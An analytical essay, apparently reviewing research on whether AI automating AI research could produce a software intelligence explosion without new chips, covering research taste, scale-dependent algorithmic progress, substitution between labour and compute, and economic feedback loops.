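Research taste matters for serial depth because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Suppose a new training method requires ten improvements, each building on the last, and every experiment takes a week and uses all the laboratory's chips. If one experiment in four works, then on average each improvement takes four weeks and the project takes 40.

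Extra copies of the same researchers can suggest more experiments, but the chips can still run only one at a time. If the researchers instead had 3.7 times the taste, more than nine in ten of their experiments would succeed, and they would finish in about 11 weeks on the same hardware. Without better taste, the laboratory would need enough chips to run four different experiments at once to finish in about 15 weeks.

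Neither approach can bring the project below ten weeks as long as it needs ten improvements in sequence. To go faster, a better researcher would have to find a shorter route, perhaps by seeing that three of the improvements are unnecessary or that a one-day test would settle a question as well as a one-week test. The AI Futures Model multiplies research effort by taste, so a tenfold gain in taste counts as a tenfold gain in speed whether or not a shorter route exists. This could make its forecasts too fast when taste is very high.

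Some developers are already trying to automate the choice of experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Weston and Foerster (2026) note that an AI research agent can propose far more experiments than it can run. They train a separate model to rank the proposals in advance, so that a fixed compute budget goes to the most promising ones. Such a system improves taste without adding researchers or chips, though it can only choose among experiments the agent proposes.

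How far taste can improve on fixed hardware depends on how it is acquired. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on LessWrong, describes taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. If researchers learn it mainly from the results of earlier experiments, AI systems cannot keep improving their taste by thinking harder alone. They could start by studying records of past experiments, which contain far more results than any person could study. But those records would become less useful as research moved to new methods, and the systems would then have to run new experiments or learn more from each one.

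## What if algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware?

AI software became thousands of times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computation used in training grew about ten-million-fold. If part of the software gain depended on the extra computation, an *r* estimated from those years is too high for a takeoff with no new chips. The dependence could arise because some methods save more computation in larger training runs, and because researchers need hardware to test their ideas.

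### Savings that grow with the training run

Suppose two new methods each cut the computation needed for a training run of 10^18 operations to a third. Method A saves a factor of 3 at every size, so on a graph of performance against the logarithm of training compute, its curve runs parallel to the old one. Method B's saving grows by a factor of 2.2 with each tenfold increase in compute, so its curve is steeper than the old one. In a run of 10^22 operations, B saves a factor of 70.

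Takeoff models multiply physical computation by a single number for software quality. This works for method A, but with method B that number depends on the hardware. A laboratory that adopted B and kept enlarging its training runs would measure better software every year without inventing anything new.

The figure of 2.2 is for a real method, the transformer, which dates from 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an older design for language models, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). In the paper's extrapolation, the transformer's advantage grows 63% a year if training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, which is a factor of 2.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

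An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, the researchers trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements over an LSTM together saved a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate savings. Published estimates for three things they did not test, including better data, brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

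Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformers to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements behave like method A.

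At 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, replacing LSTMs with early transformers gives an extrapolated 352-fold saving in compute. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the saving by 3.7. A 2020 recipe had recommended models too large for their data, a mistake that reduces efficiency more in larger runs. All other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. The total saving is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

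This is a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations. Few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs at larger sizes, and better settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the total. But 3,360 is less than a sixth of 22,000, so much of the measured progress remains unexplained.

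The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over plain transformers of the same size. A takeoff requires gains over the best current methods, so a fast trend measured against an old method is weak evidence that such gains will continue.

### The copy model's correction

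The copy model's factor of 9/16 for fixed hardware is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition takes to double, 9 months and 16 months. OpenAI's 16-month estimate is for matching AlexNet, a system from 2012. As methods improved, the training runs that matched AlexNet became smaller, so the estimate largely misses methods that help only in large runs. According to Forethought, the 9-month estimate comes from Epoch AI's broader analysis, which covers 2012 to 2022. If growing hardware explains the whole difference, software efficiency would have doubled only 9/16 as often without that growth.

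This correction may be too large. Matching AlexNet took less and less hardware over time, whereas a laboratory in a takeoff keeps all its chips. If its researchers invent a method like B, they immediately get the full saving in their largest runs. They lose only the gains from running existing methods at larger sizes, and any discoveries possible only at those sizes.

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the loss from existing methods. An advantage that grows 63% a year grows 19-fold from 2017 to 2023 with no new invention. On a logarithmic scale, that is 36% of the total 3,360-fold gain. The table compares the effect of removing this part with the effects of two other corrections, keeping Davidson and Houlden's other adjustments to *r*.

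| Correction for fixed hardware | Multiplies *r* by | Final *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 9 months against 16 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Remove the transformer's growing advantage after 2017 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Count only the gains available at 10^16 operations | 0.37 | 0.8 |

The last row uses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that progress in runs of 10^16 operations was only about 20-fold. This row is too pessimistic for a takeoff, in which the hardware would be fixed at a very large size. The middle row is closer to that situation but leaves out the missed discoveries. Both rows apply results from language models to an *r* that came from computer vision, so they are only a check on whether 9/16 is reasonable. It seems to be, but the range spans the threshold.

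### How much came from better data?

A review of the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that software progress, including improvements after the main training run, cuts the computation needed about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times more efficient. The reviewer found this hard to believe because the two designs are not very different.

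Scale-dependent methods are one explanation, and better data is another. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, but they now select their data carefully and often have other models write text aimed at particular skills. DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. The reviewer also noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

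If most progress comes from data, a takeoff may depend less on new chips than the work on transformers suggests. AI researchers could keep improving the training material and practice tasks on the same hardware. But training a smaller model to imitate a larger one has a limit, because somebody has to train the larger model first. Generating synthetic data also takes computation, which a laboratory with fixed hardware would have to divert from other uses.

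The review therefore corrects earlier estimates of *r* in both directions. Many were based on efficiency improving threefold a year, and raising this to tenfold would roughly double *r*. But they also counted gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers, and correcting this would lower *r*. On balance, the reviewer came to think a software intelligence explosion less likely, but did not rule it out.

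### Compute as an input to research

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the finished model. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between AI labour and experiment compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies.

Each company is assumed to choose the cheapest combination of staff and research compute for the progress it wants. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. If relative wages double, compute per employee rises sixfold when the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, σ, is 2.58, and does not change when σ is zero.

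Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental prices. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

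Whitfill and Wu then redefined the second input as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. They did this because researchers may need to test a method at close to the size of the largest models if it has to work in them. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra experiments.

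Whether an explosion is possible depends on which of the two definitions is used. The table gives Whitfill and Wu's conditions in the copy models' notation and applies Davidson and Houlden's middle values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | At λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β above 1 | Met (2.4) |
| Exactly 1 | αλ/β above 1 | Met (1.2) |
| Below 1 | β below zero | Not met |

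A β below zero would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is below 1, fixed hardware caps research input, so software progress must eventually slow as ideas get harder to find.

Adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed σ completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the data for the alternative input, the number of near-frontier experiments, are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

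The figure for 2024 is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that later paper, in which they call their earlier findings inconclusive.

### Can AI researchers work around a shortage of experiments?

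With so little direct evidence, the debate has relied on analogies. In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cited an estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. They argued that a bottleneck of this strength would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, though they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he converts values of σ into a maximum speed of software progress. The table uses his formula, which gives labour and compute equal weight. Each entry shows how many times faster than today software would improve if labour grew and compute did not.

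| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson thinks an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make progress at least 10 times faster, and he doubts the limit is below 30. They could design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the training process and run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would matter little at first but could slow an explosion after a few orders of magnitude of progress. By this reasoning, the σ of 1 in his own takeoff model is probably a little too high.

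He also distrusts the manufacturing estimates for other reasons. They come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas a takeoff would change it by orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input that has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

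The limits in the table are less certain than they look because they depend on the weights of labour and compute as well as on σ. With a σ of 0.83 and unlimited labour, the limit is 32 if the weights are equal, 7.6 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, and 243 if it has one-third. Davidson also applies the limit directly to the pace of progress. If it applied to research input instead, as in his equations with Houlden, a λ of 0.6 would reduce a limit of 32 to 8. That equals the jump in speed they assume at the start of the takeoff, so progress could never accelerate beyond its initial pace.

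Much of the disagreement concerns experiment size. Davidson argues that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, as long as the models in them stay equally capable. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the number of these a laboratory can run stays fixed. Davidson answers that this number has fallen considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

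The sceptic can explain this with scale-dependent methods. If larger training runs kept increasing the savings from existing methods, measured progress could have stayed fast even while researchers found fewer new ones. Such methods are also easy to miss in small tests. Suppose a method needs twice as much computation as the old one in a run of 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency improves by a factor of 2.2 with every tenfold increase in size. At 10^22 operations it would need about a twelfth as much computation as the old one, but a laboratory that ran only the small test would have rejected it. The opposite mistake also happens. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

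Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a method at several small sizes and extending the curve, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer. If such extrapolations are reliable over five orders of magnitude, small experiments can identify the methods that will work at the frontier, and Davidson's reply is a good one. If they are unreliable, the main evidence that past progress depended on scale is weak too, because it rests on the same kind of extrapolation. The sceptic's best case is that extrapolation works for network designs but fails for techniques that help only large models, such as training on human feedback.

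The two sides are closer in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. The sceptical reviewer at Epoch AI gives about a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year.

### What would happen with a tenth of the compute?

Another way to judge the importance of compute is to ask researchers how they would manage with less. In his exchange with Davidson, Ryan Greenblatt used guesses and poll answers to estimate that AI researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower, once they had adapted. Davidson and Houlden's middle values imply a twofold slowdown. Their equations give a 2.5-fold slowdown, with λ still at 0.6, if compute's weight in research input is raised from half to about two-thirds.

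Such answers help set the weights but do little to determine σ. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress 3.2-fold if σ is 1 and 3.6-fold if it is 0.83, and these figures are too close to distinguish with a survey of guesses. A hundredfold cut would slow progress 10-fold or 17-fold, respectively. Those figures would be easier to distinguish, but few researchers have any experience of working under such a cut.

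Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds is the share of research money that AI companies spend on compute. They used it to estimate *r* for language models a second time, from OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025 instead of counts of published papers. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, which gives a weighted average of about 3.2-fold. Training efficiency improved roughly threefold a year, so *r* is 0.96 if compute grows along with labour. If compute is fixed, only labour contributes, with its weight of one-third, and *r* falls to 0.32.

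If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's review suggests, these figures become 2.0 and 0.67. Doubling the second to account for greater ability, as Davidson and Houlden do, raises it to 1.3. So even with fast software progress and a modest role for labour, the forecast again depends on how many copies an improvement in ability is equivalent to.

Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their estimates. They had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed it was constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up. The compute share is a guess, between 59% and 75%, and it measures the importance of compute only if markets are competitive. They recommend experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

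Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ by asking how much research productivity rises when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Given existing estimates of the other quantities, AI progress would accelerate on its own if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. This figure has been rising recently, so they do not rule out reaching the threshold soon. A shortage of experiment compute would lower it again.

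### What changes when hardware grows?

If *r* is below 1, steady growth in the number of chips can keep software improving quickly, but it cannot turn a slowdown into an explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, if all of a laboratory's hardware, both for running AI researchers and for experiments, grows at a constant rate, software eventually doubles 2*r*/(1 − *r*) times for each doubling of hardware, ignoring the ceiling on software. If a laboratory's hardware grew as fast as the total stock of AI chips, which grows 3.3-fold (1.7 doublings) a year, software would eventually double about 3 times a year with an *r* of 0.5, 14 times with an *r* of 0.8, and 31 times with an *r* of 0.9, compared with 4 times a year recently.

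A laboratory could therefore progress several times faster than today even if *r* rules out a software intelligence explosion. These figures leave out the increasing savings from methods like B, which would also return if hardware grew.

When *r* is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if hardware growth accelerates too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how this could happen. In the model, the economy has several research sectors, and advances in one make research in the others more productive. Better AI also raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

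Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory to AI and derive a condition with three parts, which have to add up to more than 1:

- the software loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and the AI finds better algorithms;
- an economic loop in which the income from better AI pays for more training compute and data;
- an economic loop in which that income pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

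The software loop's strength corresponds to *r* in the copy models. Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.7 and each of the two economic loops contributes 0.2. On its own, the software loop would slow down, but the total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. The condition assumes that additions to the stock of chips and data rise in proportion to income.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if task automation advances quickly enough.

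Six years is slow compared with the months of a software intelligence explosion, because the economic loops depend on factories and power stations. A single company can move faster than the whole economy because, as its AI improves, it can spend its higher revenue on chips that would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening. They add that most of the money AI companies spend still comes from investors rather than customers, so the speed of this loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to become.
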